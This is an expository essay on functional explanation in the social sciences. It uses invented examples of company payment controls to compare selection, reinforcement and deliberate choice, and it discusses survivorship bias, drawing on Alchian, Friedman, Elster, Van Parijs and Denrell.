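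A more serious difficulty is that we should also expect managers to give bad reasons for a rule if it is a leftover that nobody has got round to abolishing, since the people who knew its purpose have gone. Their answers therefore support a functional explanation only if staff also adjust how strictly they apply the rule in response to a problem such as fraud. Inertia is a poor explanation if staff become stricter when fraud increases and relax when it falls, but a good one if they sign everything without looking.

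If staff sign off without looking, the rule also fails a more basic requirement, that it work. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa note that showing a trait works makes a functional explanation of it more plausible, but showing that it doesn't work gives strong grounds for rejecting the explanation. If an organization adopts a policy and never carries it out, the policy cannot owe its survival to its technical efficiency, though it may survive because it looks respectable to outsiders.

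When a structure has several real effects, we also have to find out which of them belongs to the loop. Desmond suggests that fishing magic might draw attention to the people who take the risks and raise their status, which would encourage them to keep supplying everyone else with fish. Wright replies that one effect could explain the ritual while another is an accidental benefit, and that we need an observation connecting an effect with the feedback. For example, a rule requiring a second signature from another department prevents fraud and reveals duplicate orders. If a new purchasing system now catches all the duplicates and the company still keeps the rule, the saving on duplicates was probably not the reason the rule survived.

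Wright proposes a similar thought experiment for *Learning to Labour*, Paul Willis's 1977 study of working-class boys in an English school. The boys defied their teachers, left with few qualifications and became cheap unskilled labour, which suited employers. One student in the seminar thinks that the boys' own motives explain their behaviour and that the benefit to employers adds nothing. Wright asks whether something would have changed the schools or the boys if the same behaviour had badly disrupted the supply of labour. If so, the benefit to employers was helping to keep the pattern in place; if not, the student is right.

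### Why a simple correlation misleads

A working loop can make a useful structure look harmful. In the following invented example, H is a company's success in keeping fraud losses down, S is the time it spends checking payments, and T is the pressure from fraudsters. All three are deviations from a normal month, so a negative H means that losses are above normal. Two equations describe the loop:

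H = bS − cT

S = −kH

Here b is the good that an hour of checking does, c is the harm that a unit of pressure does, and k is how strongly the company responds to its losses. Putting −kH in place of S in the equation for H gives H = −bkH − cT, so H(1 + bk) = −cT. Therefore:

H = −cT/(1 + bk)

S = kcT/(1 + bk)

Suppose an hour of checking prevents 1,000 in losses (b = 1) and a unit of pressure adds 1,000 (c = 1). The company adds four hours of checking for every 1,000 by which losses exceed the normal level (k = 4). The table compares two such companies, with H in thousands.

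| Pressure (T) | Extra hours of checking (S) | H with the extra checks | H without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | −2 | −10 |
| 20 | 16 | −4 | −20 |

The company that checks more also loses more. Someone who knew only S and H would calculate that each extra hour of checking goes with another 250 in losses, when each hour actually prevents 1,000. Adding more companies of the same kind would not correct this estimate, because S equals −4H in all of them and the correlation is perfectly negative. Companies in bad conditions check more because those conditions lead them to.

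Measuring the pressure does not solve the problem here either, because companies under the same pressure always check the same amount. We need a change in checking that comes from outside the loop. Suppose head office orders the company facing a pressure of 10 to do five hours of checking on top of what it chooses to do, so that S = −4H + 5. The company settles at S = 9 and H = −1. Total checking rises by only one hour because, as losses fall, staff cut four of the hours they were doing by choice. Losses fall by 1,000, which is the true effect of that one extra hour.

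Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa make the same point about central heating. A good thermostat removes most of the variation in room temperature, so to measure the furnace's effect we would need something other than the thermostat to switch it on and off at random. The better the loop works, the harder its benefit is to see. If k were 99 instead of 4, a pressure of 10 would leave losses only 100 above normal. A new finance director might conclude that fraud is no longer a problem and stop the extra checks, and losses would then rise to 10,000 above normal.

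The equations give the level at which a company settles, but the company takes time to reach it. Suppose pressure jumps from 0 to 10, and each month the company closes a tenth of the gap between its current checking and the amount its current losses call for. Extra checking rises to 4 hours, then 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. Excess losses fall from 10,000 to 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,500, approaching 2,000. If the company closed the whole gap at once, it would add 40 hours after the first bad month and overshoot badly. Losses stay above normal while the pressure lasts, because the company does extra checking only in response to extra losses.

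### Structures that outlast their usefulness

If pressure falls from 20 back to 0, extra checking in the equations also falls, from 16 hours to 0. A real company might well keep doing all 16 hours. Stinchcombe's chapter contrasts functional explanation with what he calls historicist explanation, in which a past cause created a trait and the trait has since sustained itself, whatever it now contributes.

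Sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover once it is spent, are one way this happens. Suppose two payment systems each cost 150,000 to install and last ten years. The old one costs 30,000 a year to run and the new one 20,000. With installation spread over ten years, a company starting from nothing would choose the new system, at 35,000 a year, over the old one, at 45,000. A company with the same needs that had just installed the old system would keep it, because running it costs 30,000 a year and switching would cost 35,000.

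The people who work with a trait can also reproduce it. Current signatories train their successors, and the company hires a payments controller whose job depends on the rule. We can tell this apart from sunk costs by waiting for the old system to wear out. If sunk costs were the reason for keeping the procedure, the company should then abandon it. If the payments controller was the reason, the company will probably pay to build the same procedure into the new software.

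Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa compare traits that have lost their function with the human appendix, which may survive by inertia. They credit Durkheim with recognizing in 1895 that a social practice can lose all its usefulness and continue through force of custom. A historicist explanation can also apply to useful traits. Driving on the right prevents collisions, but driving on the left would work equally well, and switching is hard once a country has settled on one side.

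History and function can therefore explain different things about the same trait, and Stinchcombe allowed for a mixture of the two, which he called functional historicism. In the company, the founder's habits might explain why it uses two signatures rather than audits, while its low losses explain why nobody has looked for an alternative. If the rule stopped working, we would expect the company to replace it, perhaps with audits. On a purely historicist explanation, the company would keep the rule even then.

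### States that nothing disturbs

Low losses in that example preserve the rule by removing any reason to change it. Elster considered a general model of this kind, an absorbing Markov process, which he credited to Stinchcombe. In such a process, a system moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state, until it enters one that it does not leave. Applied to society, the model implies that institutions keep changing until they reach a state with no pressure for further change. Elster allowed, in a footnote to his 1982 article, that this could be a basis for functional explanation if modified to explain an institution by the absence of destabilizing effects rather than the presence of stabilizing ones.

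A hypothetical case with four payment procedures shows why the modification matters. Three of them cause so many complaints that any company using one abandons it within a year and picks one of the other three at random. The fourth causes no complaints, so companies that adopt it keep it. A company that starts with one of the first three has a one in three chance each year of switching to the fourth. After five years, 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent, of such companies will be using it. The fourth procedure may cause no complaints because it prevents fraud, but it may also be because suppliers get their money quickly, or because nobody using it records fraud and so directors never hear of any.

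Van Parijs uses the example of an irregular stone on a beach to show that stability does not prove function. The stone has one broad, flat side. Waves easily move it from any other position, but once it lands on the flat side it tends to stay there. That position is an absorbing state, or close to one, which explains why the stone is usually found in it. Yet lying on its flat side has no function for the stone or for anything else.

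He adds that the language of Markov processes suits systems with separate states, while the language of homeostasis suits those that vary continuously. His objection that a tendency to return to a steady level is not enough for a functional explanation therefore applies to Stinchcombe's model as well. For example, a marble in a hollow rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but being at the bottom doesn't benefit the marble.

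In other examples, it seems right to explain the final position by its benefit. A sleeping man shifts about until he is comfortable, a baby crawls over cold tiles until it reaches a rug, and a hungry paramecium, a single-celled organism, moves at random until it meets food. Van Parijs argues that these explanations succeed because natural selection has given the organism a useful tendency to keep moving until conditions improve, or because past discomfort has taught it a habit, and not because of absorption. Similarly, if a company's directors keep a procedure because they have learned that losses fall when they use it, its benefit helps to explain why it is there, but if they have merely stopped receiving complaints, we do not yet know that it has a benefit.

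Van Parijs finds one case harder to dismiss, a version from Marx of Elster's example of social mobility, in which able recruits strengthen the ruling class. A society without mobility may be unstable, but once mobility appears, the society stays that way. No discomfort drives the change and no rival societies compete, yet it seems reasonable to explain mobility by the way it strengthens the ruling class. Van Parijs wonders whether this is any better than explaining a man's obesity by its "function" of preventing the exercise that would cure it. It seems better, provided that a strong ruling class keeps mobility in place. The benefit would then be one of the causes in the loop, whereas the man's obesity maintains itself through effects that don't benefit him.

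Van Parijs also answers Elster's doubt that institutions can keep up with changing social conditions. He grants that social conditions change faster than natural ones, but argues that dissatisfaction can make a society change its practices faster, which biological populations cannot do. He therefore sees only a difference of degree. He acknowledges that a process that stops at the first tolerable state gives us reason to expect only that very bad arrangements will not last long, not that the best one will prevail.

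### Expected and actual effects

Stinchcombe's standard example of a functional explanation is a person who wants something and acts to get it. Wright identifies this as the main difference between Stinchcombe and Elster. Stinchcombe counts ordinary explanations by motive as a kind of functional explanation, while Elster keeps the two apart because a motive involves anticipated effects and a function involves actual ones. In the seminar, held two days after the 2004 American presidential election, one student wanted to use Stinchcombe's model to explain George W. Bush's victory. If an explanation cites what Bush's policies would do for various groups of voters, given their interests, Stinchcombe would call it functional and Elster would call it intentional.

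The choice of terms matters because expectations can be wrong. Wright points out that, on Stinchcombe's usage, the effects people anticipate would be certain to happen only if those people had perfect information. Directors who watch the losses can drop a payment rule soon after it stops working, whereas directors who merely expect it to work will keep it. Calling both explanations functional hides that difference, so Elster's distinction is more useful here.

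Explaining a feature by people's intentions is harder to distinguish from explaining it by its function once people have seen the results of what they chose. Wright describes powerful capitalists who press for a regulation because they believe it will benefit them. It does, and they continue to support it because they expect the benefits to continue. Elster would say that their beliefs and strategies explain the regulation, and that mentioning its function adds nothing. Wright is not completely sure that Elster is right. This doubt is reasonable, because the capitalists would have turned against the regulation if it had harmed them. Its actual effects therefore help cause its survival, even though they do so by changing what people expect.

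Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa go further and call it an "enormous mistake" to restrict functional explanation to effects that nobody intends or recognizes because, like Jackson, they think few effects stay hidden from everyone involved. They treat deliberate design mainly as a source of new variants, and look to later events to explain which variants last. Their examples include the air-filled bicycle tyre, which its designers meant to reduce vibration. Producers later presented it as a way to go faster, which won over riders who had not cared about vibration. The designers' purpose explains why the tyre existed, but much of its spread depended on speed, an advantage they had not been aiming for.

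Wright's remarks on war suggest when each of the two kinds of explanation applies. A government's decision to go to war can hardly depend on anything except the effects it anticipates. Militarism, however, can last long enough in a society for its actual effects to feed back on it.

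## Three processes that can keep a trait in place

A company may still have a two-signature rule because companies without one went bankrupt, which is selection among organizations. Its directors may also have kept the rule because they were satisfied with the fraud figures, which is reinforcement, or because they expect it to prevent fraud, which is deliberate choice. All three processes can operate in the same company, and any of them can leave most companies with a useful rule. But they need different conditions and lead to different predictions about what happens when the rule stops being useful.

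Van Parijs distinguishes selection from reinforcement. In selection, a trait becomes established because the organizations that have it survive and multiply, and nobody has to notice why they do. Reinforcement acts directly on the trait, inside an organization. It depends on whether people are satisfied with the results, and some of them have to register, however vaguely and occasionally, that the trait is producing those results. Reinforcement can also explain a change within a single company, whereas selection explains only changes in a population of companies. Van Parijs considers reinforcement by far the most important basis for functional explanations in the social sciences.

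### Selection among organizations

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian describes how selection can work without anyone understanding it. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though we might call them wise. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

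For selection to make a trait common among organizations, four conditions have to hold:

1. Organizations differ in the trait.
2. The trait itself affects whether they survive or how fast they grow.
3. Organizations keep the trait, and growing, new or imitating organizations copy it.
4. Conditions stay the same for long enough that the differences in survival or growth add up.

If a regulator makes every company require two signatures, the first condition fails, because there are no companies without the rule to go bankrupt.

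The third condition is easier to overlook. In an invented example, 1 per cent of companies have the rule. Each year 8 per cent of these close, compared with 10 per cent of other companies. New companies replace those that close, but only 1 per cent of the new ones have the rule. Companies with the rule last 12.5 years on average instead of 10, but that is the rule's only advantage, so its share of companies levels off at about 1.25 per cent. If 3 per cent of the surviving companies with the rule also abandon it each year, only about 89 per cent (0.92 × 0.97) of companies with the rule are still open and still have it a year later, whereas 90 per cent of the other companies are still open. The rule can then become rarer even though it helps companies survive.

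Organizational ecologists, who study the births and deaths of organizations, think that strong inertia keeps organizations from changing much after their founding. This inertia would help satisfy the third condition, since a company that cannot change its payment rules keeps them.

When all four conditions hold, selection can explain why a trait is common even if nobody knows what the trait does, which is why Elster made an exception for competing firms. Selection is weak among organizations that can lose money and stay open, such as government ministries or subsidiaries whose parent companies cover their losses. Selection also depends on an organization's overall performance, so a rule that saves 30,000 a year will hardly affect the survival of a company whose profits rise and fall by millions.

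The process is harder to identify when the supposed unit of selection is a whole society than when it is a company, since we can at least count company closures. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, reports that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described an evolutionary mechanism that in effect filters a society's institutions, keeping those best adapted to their roles. An institution such as the Hopi rain ceremony would help its society succeed, and that success would keep the institution going. Curren thinks this idea runs into difficulties when applied to social life, and that any explanation that did fit it would be a special case of explaining a pattern by adding up what individuals do.

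### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Selection for a trait occurs when the trait causes its carriers to survive or grow. Selection of a trait requires only that its carriers survive or grow more than others, for whatever reason.

Suppose a firm sells accounting software that warns companies before they run out of cash. The software also requires two signatures on every payment, because its programmers happened to copy that feature from a bank. Companies that use the software go bankrupt less often and expand, and the two-signature rule spreads with them. There is selection for the cash warnings but only selection of the two-signature rule, because the rule's effect on fraud played no part in its spread. A functional explanation of the rule would therefore be wrong, even though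 selection took place and the rule may prevent fraud.

To separate the effects of the two features, we need companies that have one without the other. Suppose 10 per cent of companies with the software close within ten years, whether or not they have switched off the two-signature rule, and 30 per cent of companies without the software close in the same period, whether or not they have such a rule of their own. That would be evidence that the rule makes no difference to survival. If every company with the software kept both features and no other company had either, we could not use closure rates to work out which one mattered.

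Imitation can spread useless traits in a similar way. Alchian argues that managers who cannot work out which action will be profitable look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. He explains conventional mark-ups and "orthodox" accounting ratios this way. Some of these common features will have contributed nothing to the firms' success. But a firm that copies badly may stumble on something better, which others then copy.

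### From positive profits to maximum profits

Alchian wanted economics not to depend on the assumption that firms maximize profits. He adopted the economist Gerhard Tintner's argument that, under uncertainty, a firm cannot decide what to do by trying to maximize profits. Each action has a range of possible profits, and these ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a lower risk of a large loss, a firm can prefer either, but it makes no sense to ask which maximizes profit.

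Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. Selection can therefore favour only what somebody has tried. Alchian concludes that how common a practice becomes depends on the probability that someone will try it and the probability that it will survive once tried. If no company has asked its bank to telephone before releasing large payments, this control cannot spread by selection, however well it would work.

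Alchian also thinks that luck plays a large part in survival. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. A company may therefore have lasted a century by chance. To judge whether it did, we would have to know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

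Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made a stronger claim. In a passage quoted in *Special Issue Introduction*, an editorial on evolutionary approaches to strategy and organization, he argued that a business prospers and can expand whenever it happens to behave as a rational and informed maximizer of returns would. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and can survive only with outside help. Friedman thought that this "natural selection" helped to validate the hypothesis that firms maximize returns. The editorial notes that Alchian's version is much milder, because in his view selection leads to relatively better outcomes, not necessarily the best ones.

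The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's argument in work he began as a doctoral student and published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964). Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls building simple models of an industry undergoing selection, which indicated that Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, adds that Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour maximizers. Winter also thought Alchian had neglected how successful behaviour lasts and passes from one firm to another. A firm that earns the highest profit by accident does not know what it did right, so other firms can hardly learn from it. Selection is also weak where competition is weak.

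A pricing habit shows how Friedman's conclusion can fail. Suppose a shop always charges 50 per cent more than its cost per item, and a 1 per cent rise in price reduces its sales by about e per cent. If e and the cost per item are constant, the price that maximizes profit is the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). When e is 3, this is 1.5 times the cost, so the shop's habit happens to be the best one, and the shop outgrows its rivals. Later, customers become less sensitive to price and e falls to 2. The best price is now twice the cost, but the shop still adds 50 per cent, because selection made a particular mark-up common without producing shops that look for the best one.

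Selection supports Friedman's hypothesis only if successful firms turn their profits into growth and keep behaving in the way that made them successful, and if that behaviour remains the best available. These conditions are much the same as those listed above, and each can fail. An essay on the website Evonomics criticizes Friedman for assuming, without considering other hypotheses, that some process, whether genetic selection, learning or culture, had produced people who resemble the maximizers of economic theory.

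Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, warns economists to keep strict selection arguments apart from arguments that covertly rely on people's purposes. Someone who claims that the market selected the two-signature rule might mean that companies without it failed. But they might also mean that managers saw the rule working and kept it, which is reinforcement, or that managers heard about the rule and adopted it because they thought it would work, which is deliberate choice. Neither of these processes requires any company to fail.

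### Reinforcement

Reinforcement generalizes operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats an action because the action has brought it food. In a company, reinforcement requires someone who sees the results of a practice and has the authority to change it. For example, a company starts requiring a second signature, perhaps for no good reason, and losses from fraud fall, so the finance director keeps the rule. If losses had risen, she would have tried something else.

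In the version that Van Parijs relies on most, people leave a practice alone while its results stay above a threshold, even if a different practice would do better. When results fall below the threshold, they change things more or less blindly until results are acceptable again. He notes that the threshold can move as expectations change. Directors whose company once lost 100,000 a year to fraud may be content with losses of 50,000. After several years at 20,000, they may treat 50,000 as a crisis and start changing rules that had satisfied them before.

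Van Parijs argues that reinforcement can support explanations by latent functions, even though it requires some awareness. The person who first tried the practice need not have foreseen the benefit. Some people have to recognize it at some time, but most can be unaware of it most of the time. For example, a finance director may have noticed years ago that the second signature reduced losses and told her staff never to remove it, and today's clerks may follow the rule without knowing why. This stretches Elster's definition a little, because the people who notice a benefit are usually among those who enjoy it. A trait can also owe its presence to results that nobody has checked for a long time, so a company that stopped checking will keep using the rule even if it no longer works.

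Alchian doubts that trial and error leads firms to the best practice. It would do so only if firms could tell whether each trial had succeeded and if every step were an improvement. He compares a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down for a while or hop to another rock. Similarly, a company might do best with fully automated checks on payments, but if a half-automated system let through more fraud than requiring two signatures had, the company would go back to signatures after one bad quarter.

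Reinforcement also depends on the number of trials. Van Parijs contrasts habits of speech, where many individuals each go through their own trial and error, with a society's system of production, where the whole society has to change before anyone can see the effect. If such changes are rare, the best system has little chance of ever prevailing, and if they are frequent, no system lasts long enough for us to say that the society has settled on it. We could still explain the changes by what people expected from them, rightly or wrongly, but not by effects that people had registered. He thinks the threshold version reduces this problem, because a society that changes only when results are very bad needs few trials to get away from the worst systems. A company makes thousands of payments a year but may merge with a competitor only once in its history, so reinforcement explains its payment checks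 much better than its mergers.

People also have to agree, more or less, on which results are satisfactory. Van Parijs regards this as the most serious difficulty for functional explanations in Marxism. When one economic system replaces another, the ruling class loses even in the long run, so the change may not happen even if most people would gain from it. Within a company, the sales department may object to delayed payments while the finance department welcomes low losses. Whether the company keeps the rule then depends on which department has authority over it. Anyone who explains a trait by reinforcement therefore has to identify whose satisfaction keeps it in place.

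The anthropologist Michel Verdon (1985) thinks that satisfaction explains nothing. His *Midwife or Toad*, a review of Van Parijs's book on the subject, considers Durkheim's theory that religious rituals tighten the bonds between individuals and their group. Van Parijs adds that a group has these rituals because they maximize people's chances of satisfaction. Verdon replies that this addition raises no new questions and does not make the theory easier to test. We could just as well suppose that big gatherings cause friction, and that people hold them to remind themselves how much better off they are living apart. Both explanations appeal to satisfaction, and we have no way to choose between them.

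This objection is right if our only evidence that people were satisfied is that they kept the practice. It has much less force if we can measure the results separately. We could ask a company's directors what level of fraud losses they would tolerate, record the actual losses for several years, and see whether they change the rules when losses exceed that level. If they don't, we would have to give up the explanation.

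### Deliberate choice

Deliberate choice requires people who know of some alternatives, have beliefs about their effects, and have the power to adopt one. They choose the alternative whose expected effects they prefer and keep it as long as they expect it to do better than the others. An intentional explanation describes this process.

Deliberate choice depends on expectations, so it can explain things that selection and reinforcement cannot. A company can forbid payments to unverified accounts before it has lost any money to fraud and before any other company has tried such a ban. It can also foresee a better arrangement and adopt it directly, skipping intermediate steps that would make things worse. But the expectations may be wrong, and effects that nobody expected do not influence the choice.

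Individual choices can also produce a result that nobody chose. Curren describes a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which 35 white and 35 black people live in random order along a row of 70 houses. Each wants not to be in a racial minority in their neighbourhood, defined as their own house and the four houses on each side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this wish. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row has turned into six segregated clusters. People's wishes explain why they move and why they stop, but nobody wanted segregation, and no benefit of segregation helped to bring it about. An industry could settle on a single payment rule in much the same way if each finance director only wanted to avoid standing out when the auditors came.

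Curren thinks an outcome is somebody's design only if the same person or group foresees it, tries to bring it about and has the power to succeed. A trader may foresee that the price of beets will reach a certain level, and may even try to push it there, but the outcome is not the trader's design if the trader has no influence on the price. This suggests that Elster's conditions are too strict in excluding every effect that the beneficiaries recognize. If a clerk benefits from the second signature and knows that it reveals duplicate orders, but has no say over the rule, the clerk's knowledge does not help explain why the company keeps it.

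In other cases people foresee a benefit and want it, but none of them can obtain it alone. Van Parijs gives the example of the shorter working day, which capitalists saw was in their own long-term interest as well as that of workers. No individual capitalist would take the first step, because they faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by not cooperating even though all would gain if everyone cooperated. The change came about only because the working class demanded it and fought for it. We therefore cannot assume that organizations will choose a trait just because they would all be better off if they all had it.

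### Whether adaptation keeps pace with change

Elster doubted that institutions could adapt fast enough to keep up with their social environment, and Van Parijs replied that dissatisfaction speeds up adaptation. To see who is right, we need to know how fast each process works.

Take the invented closure rates again, 8 per cent a year for companies with the two-signature rule and 10 per cent for the others. This time, let new companies have the rule in the same proportion as existing ones. At the start, 1 per cent of companies have the rule, so the ratio of companies with it to companies without it is 1 to 99. Each year this ratio grows by a factor r = 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. Half of all companies have the rule when the ratio reaches 1. The number of years t this takes is given by:

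rᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln r

If only closures are counted, t is about 209 years. Now suppose that companies with the rule also expand, so that the ratio of their total size (in branches, for example) to that of the other companies is multiplied by 1.2 each year. If they start with 1 per cent of all branches, they will have half after about 25 years.

| | Yearly factor (r) | Years to reach half | Share after 20 years |
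|---|---|---|---|
| Closures alone | 1.022 | 209 | 1.5% |
| Faster growth | 1.2 | 25 | 28% |

If the conditions that make the rule useful change every 20 years, closures alone will barely have begun to spread it. The faster process will still have left it in a minority of branches, and it requires companies with the rule to grow about a hundredfold relative to the rest over 25 years. A new way of running shops might produce that much growth for a retail chain, but a payment rule could not. Elster's doubt is therefore well founded for most traits that spread by selection, especially those that spread only because other organizations close.

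Reinforcement can be much faster because, as Van Parijs rightly says, dissatisfaction makes a great difference. Suppose satisfied companies have a 1 per cent chance each year of changing their payment procedure, while dissatisfied ones have a 30 per cent chance. If a new kind of fraud makes the old procedure useless and companies notice their losses, about half will have abandoned it after two years. At the rate for satisfied companies, this would take 69 years.

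However, a company that drops a bad procedure may replace it with another bad one. If only one in ten of the alternatives works and companies choose among them at random, a dissatisfied company has a 3 per cent chance each year of finding one that works. It then takes about 23 years for half of the companies to succeed. Directors who understand the new fraud can immediately choose a procedure that stops it, so deliberate choice may achieve in a year what would take decades by random trial and error. If the directors have misunderstood the fraud, they can all adopt a useless procedure just as quickly.

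A further obstacle, according to Alchian, is that a firm cannot compare the results of two actions when conditions keep changing, because the change in conditions may explain the difference. The firm can still tell whether its results are tolerable, but not whether they are as good as they could be. His argument fits the threshold version of reinforcement well. Van Parijs thinks the difference from biology is only one of degree, and the calculations support him, but that difference may still be decisive for a practice whose results take ten years to appear.

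Frequent change does not always prevent selection either, because some traits help organizations cope with change. Freeman and Hannan (1983), in *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, studied this in restaurants in 18 Californian cities, chosen to differ as much as possible in how demand changed. They thought that organizations' environments change too much for the equilibrium theories of biology to apply, and they asked whether the breadth of what an organization offers affects its chances of closing. They coded the menus for features such as length and seasonality. Specialists had a short menu built around one type of food, and generalists had a broader one. They also looked at how much demand varied from month to month and at its "grain", which is fine when conditions alternate quickly and coarse when they come in longer spells.

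They predicted that generalists would close more often than specialists in fine-grained environments, however much demand varied. In coarse-grained environments with large variations, they expected generalists to close less often. The intuition is that a specialist can survive a short slump but not a long one, while a generalist bears the cost of its long menu all the time. The data supported the first prediction only weakly and the second strongly.

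This is better evidence for selection than a plausible story about survival, because it is based on actual closures. It also suggests that the fourth condition, that circumstances must stay stable, is less strict than it sounds, since demand can keep changing as long as the pattern of change stays much the same. The closures do not show that broad menus became more common, which also depends on what new restaurants serve and whether existing ones change their menus. If restaurants with broad menus also tend to have richer owners, they may have survived because of the owners' money, in which case there was selection of broad menus but not selection for them.

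### The evidence each process would leave

If we follow the same companies over time, we can measure how much of a trait's spread is due to closures. The invented figures below cover 1,000 companies over ten years and show how many have the two-signature rule after we account for each kind of change in turn.

| | With the rule | Without it | Share with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
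| After closures | 180 | 600 | 23% |
| After survivors change their rules | 360 | 420 | 46% |
| After new companies enter | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A quarter of the companies without the rule closed, compared with a tenth of those that had it, but closures account for only about 3 of the 30 percentage points by which the rule's share rose. Most of the increase came from surviving companies, 210 of which adopted the rule while 30 dropped it. Looking only at closure rates could therefore lead someone to overstate the role of selection. *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning* (Dobrev, Kim and Hannan, 2001) covers both kinds of change among French, German and British car makers. It examines how crowding in the centre of the market affected the rates at which firms failed and changed the breadth of what they offered.

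We cannot tell from the counts why the 210 companies adopted the rule. If reinforcement was responsible, companies should have experimented with their payment rules mainly after losing money to fraud, kept the second signature if their losses then fell, and dropped it if they didn't. If the companies chose the rule for its expected effects, many should have adopted it after something changed their expectations, such as a consultant's report or a well-known fraud at another company, even where their own losses were low. The expected benefit should also appear in board minutes from before the company had any results.

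Managers' own accounts are useful evidence about choice and reinforcement, but they cannot rule out selection. Alchian imagines that wages rise and that every businessman, when asked, truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will come to use less labour.

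The processes also differ in how companies respond when beliefs about a rule don't match the facts. If fraudsters learn to forge the second signature, companies that watch their losses should usually be the first to drop the rule, unless sunk costs in software deter them. If the rule still works but a newspaper wrongly reports that forgers have defeated it, companies that rely on expectations should drop it within months, while companies that rely on their own loss figures should keep it.

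## What surviving organizations can and cannot show

To measure how much closures contributed to a trait's spread, we need records of the companies that closed. Most people who write about organizations don't have these records, so they compare companies that are still open, some with the trait and some without it. If they then draw conclusions about all organizations, they make an error called survivorship bias.

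Some traits do make bankruptcy more likely, which is why the error is tempting. But it doesn't follow that we can identify those traits by examining only the companies that survived. If a third of the survivors have a two-signature rule, the share of companies with the rule may have risen from a tenth or fallen from half.

An invented example shows how badly the comparison can mislead. A thousand firms adopt a risky practice, and over the next year half of them gain 20 and half lose 20. Another thousand do without it and break even. Any firm that loses more than 10 closes.

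| | With the practice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average result of all firms | 0 | 0 |
| Firms that survive | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average result of survivors | +20 | 0 |

The practice has no average benefit and halves a firm's chance of survival, so selection reduces its share of firms from half to a third. But someone who arrives after the closures will find that firms with the practice earn 20 more than the others, and may well recommend it. The practice's declining share is evidence against it, but a latecomer can't see the decline without knowing how many firms had the practice at the start.

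### Why risky practices look good

The organization theorist Jerker Denrell made the general argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Organizations learn from one another, but they can observe only those that have not yet failed, and business books and the press focus on the most successful survivors. Denrell argues that a risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance among survivors even if it is unrelated to performance among all organizations.

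*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, a review of models that explain patterns in business by luck, restates the reasoning. Each firm's performance P is a random draw from a bell curve with mean u and standard deviation s, which measures how widely results vary. Firms whose performance falls below a threshold c close. By the standard formula for a bell curve with its lower end cut off, the average performance of the survivors is:

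E[P | P > c] = u + s × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − u)/s

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve to the left of a. If s increases while the mean stays the same, the survivors' average rises, because riskier firms have more very good and very bad results, and closures remove only the bad ones.

The following invented figures compare a cautious practice (s = 5) with a risky one (s = 20). Both have an average result of 0.

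| Firms close below | Practice | Share that survives | Average result of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Cautious | 98% | 0.3 |
| −10 | Risky | 69% | 10.2 |
| +10 | Cautious | 2% | 11.9 |
| +10 | Risky | 31% | 22.8 |

When only firms with heavy losses close, the risky practice becomes rarer but looks much better, as in the example of the 2,000 firms. When an average result is not enough to survive, as might happen in an overcrowded new market, the practice looks better and also becomes more common. It then helps firms survive, because they can survive only by taking a risk. But it does not raise the average result, so a firm that would have survived anyway has no reason to copy it.

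Denrell concludes that among survivors, unreliable and poorly informed practices will look better than reliable and well-informed ones, and concentrating resources will look better than spreading them. In an article about his work, Krakovsky (2004) gives the example of popular business books that advise companies to focus on a single core business and cite many successful companies that did so. Denrell replies that some companies focused on one product perform very badly over time, and mentions Kodak and Xerox. The idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics, and Denrell realized that people would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly.

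Denrell also tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. The error here is simpler than the one about risk. Toothbrushing does not make executives' results more variable, and it seems to explain success only if we forget that unsuccessful people do it too. A two-signature rule found in every surviving company could be just as irrelevant if every bankrupt company also had it.

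The bias can also make a useful safeguard look like a waste of money. In the earlier example, companies face a one in ten chance each year of a ruinous fraud, which a two-signature rule costing 20,000 a year would prevent. After ten years, all of a thousand companies with the rule are still open, but only about 350 of a thousand without it. None of those 350 has suffered a large fraud, or it would have closed. Each has saved 200,000 by doing without the rule, so a consultant who compares the survivors will advise everyone to abolish it. Going without the rule is risky, but the consultant's comparison leaves out the roughly 650 companies that closed after a fraud.

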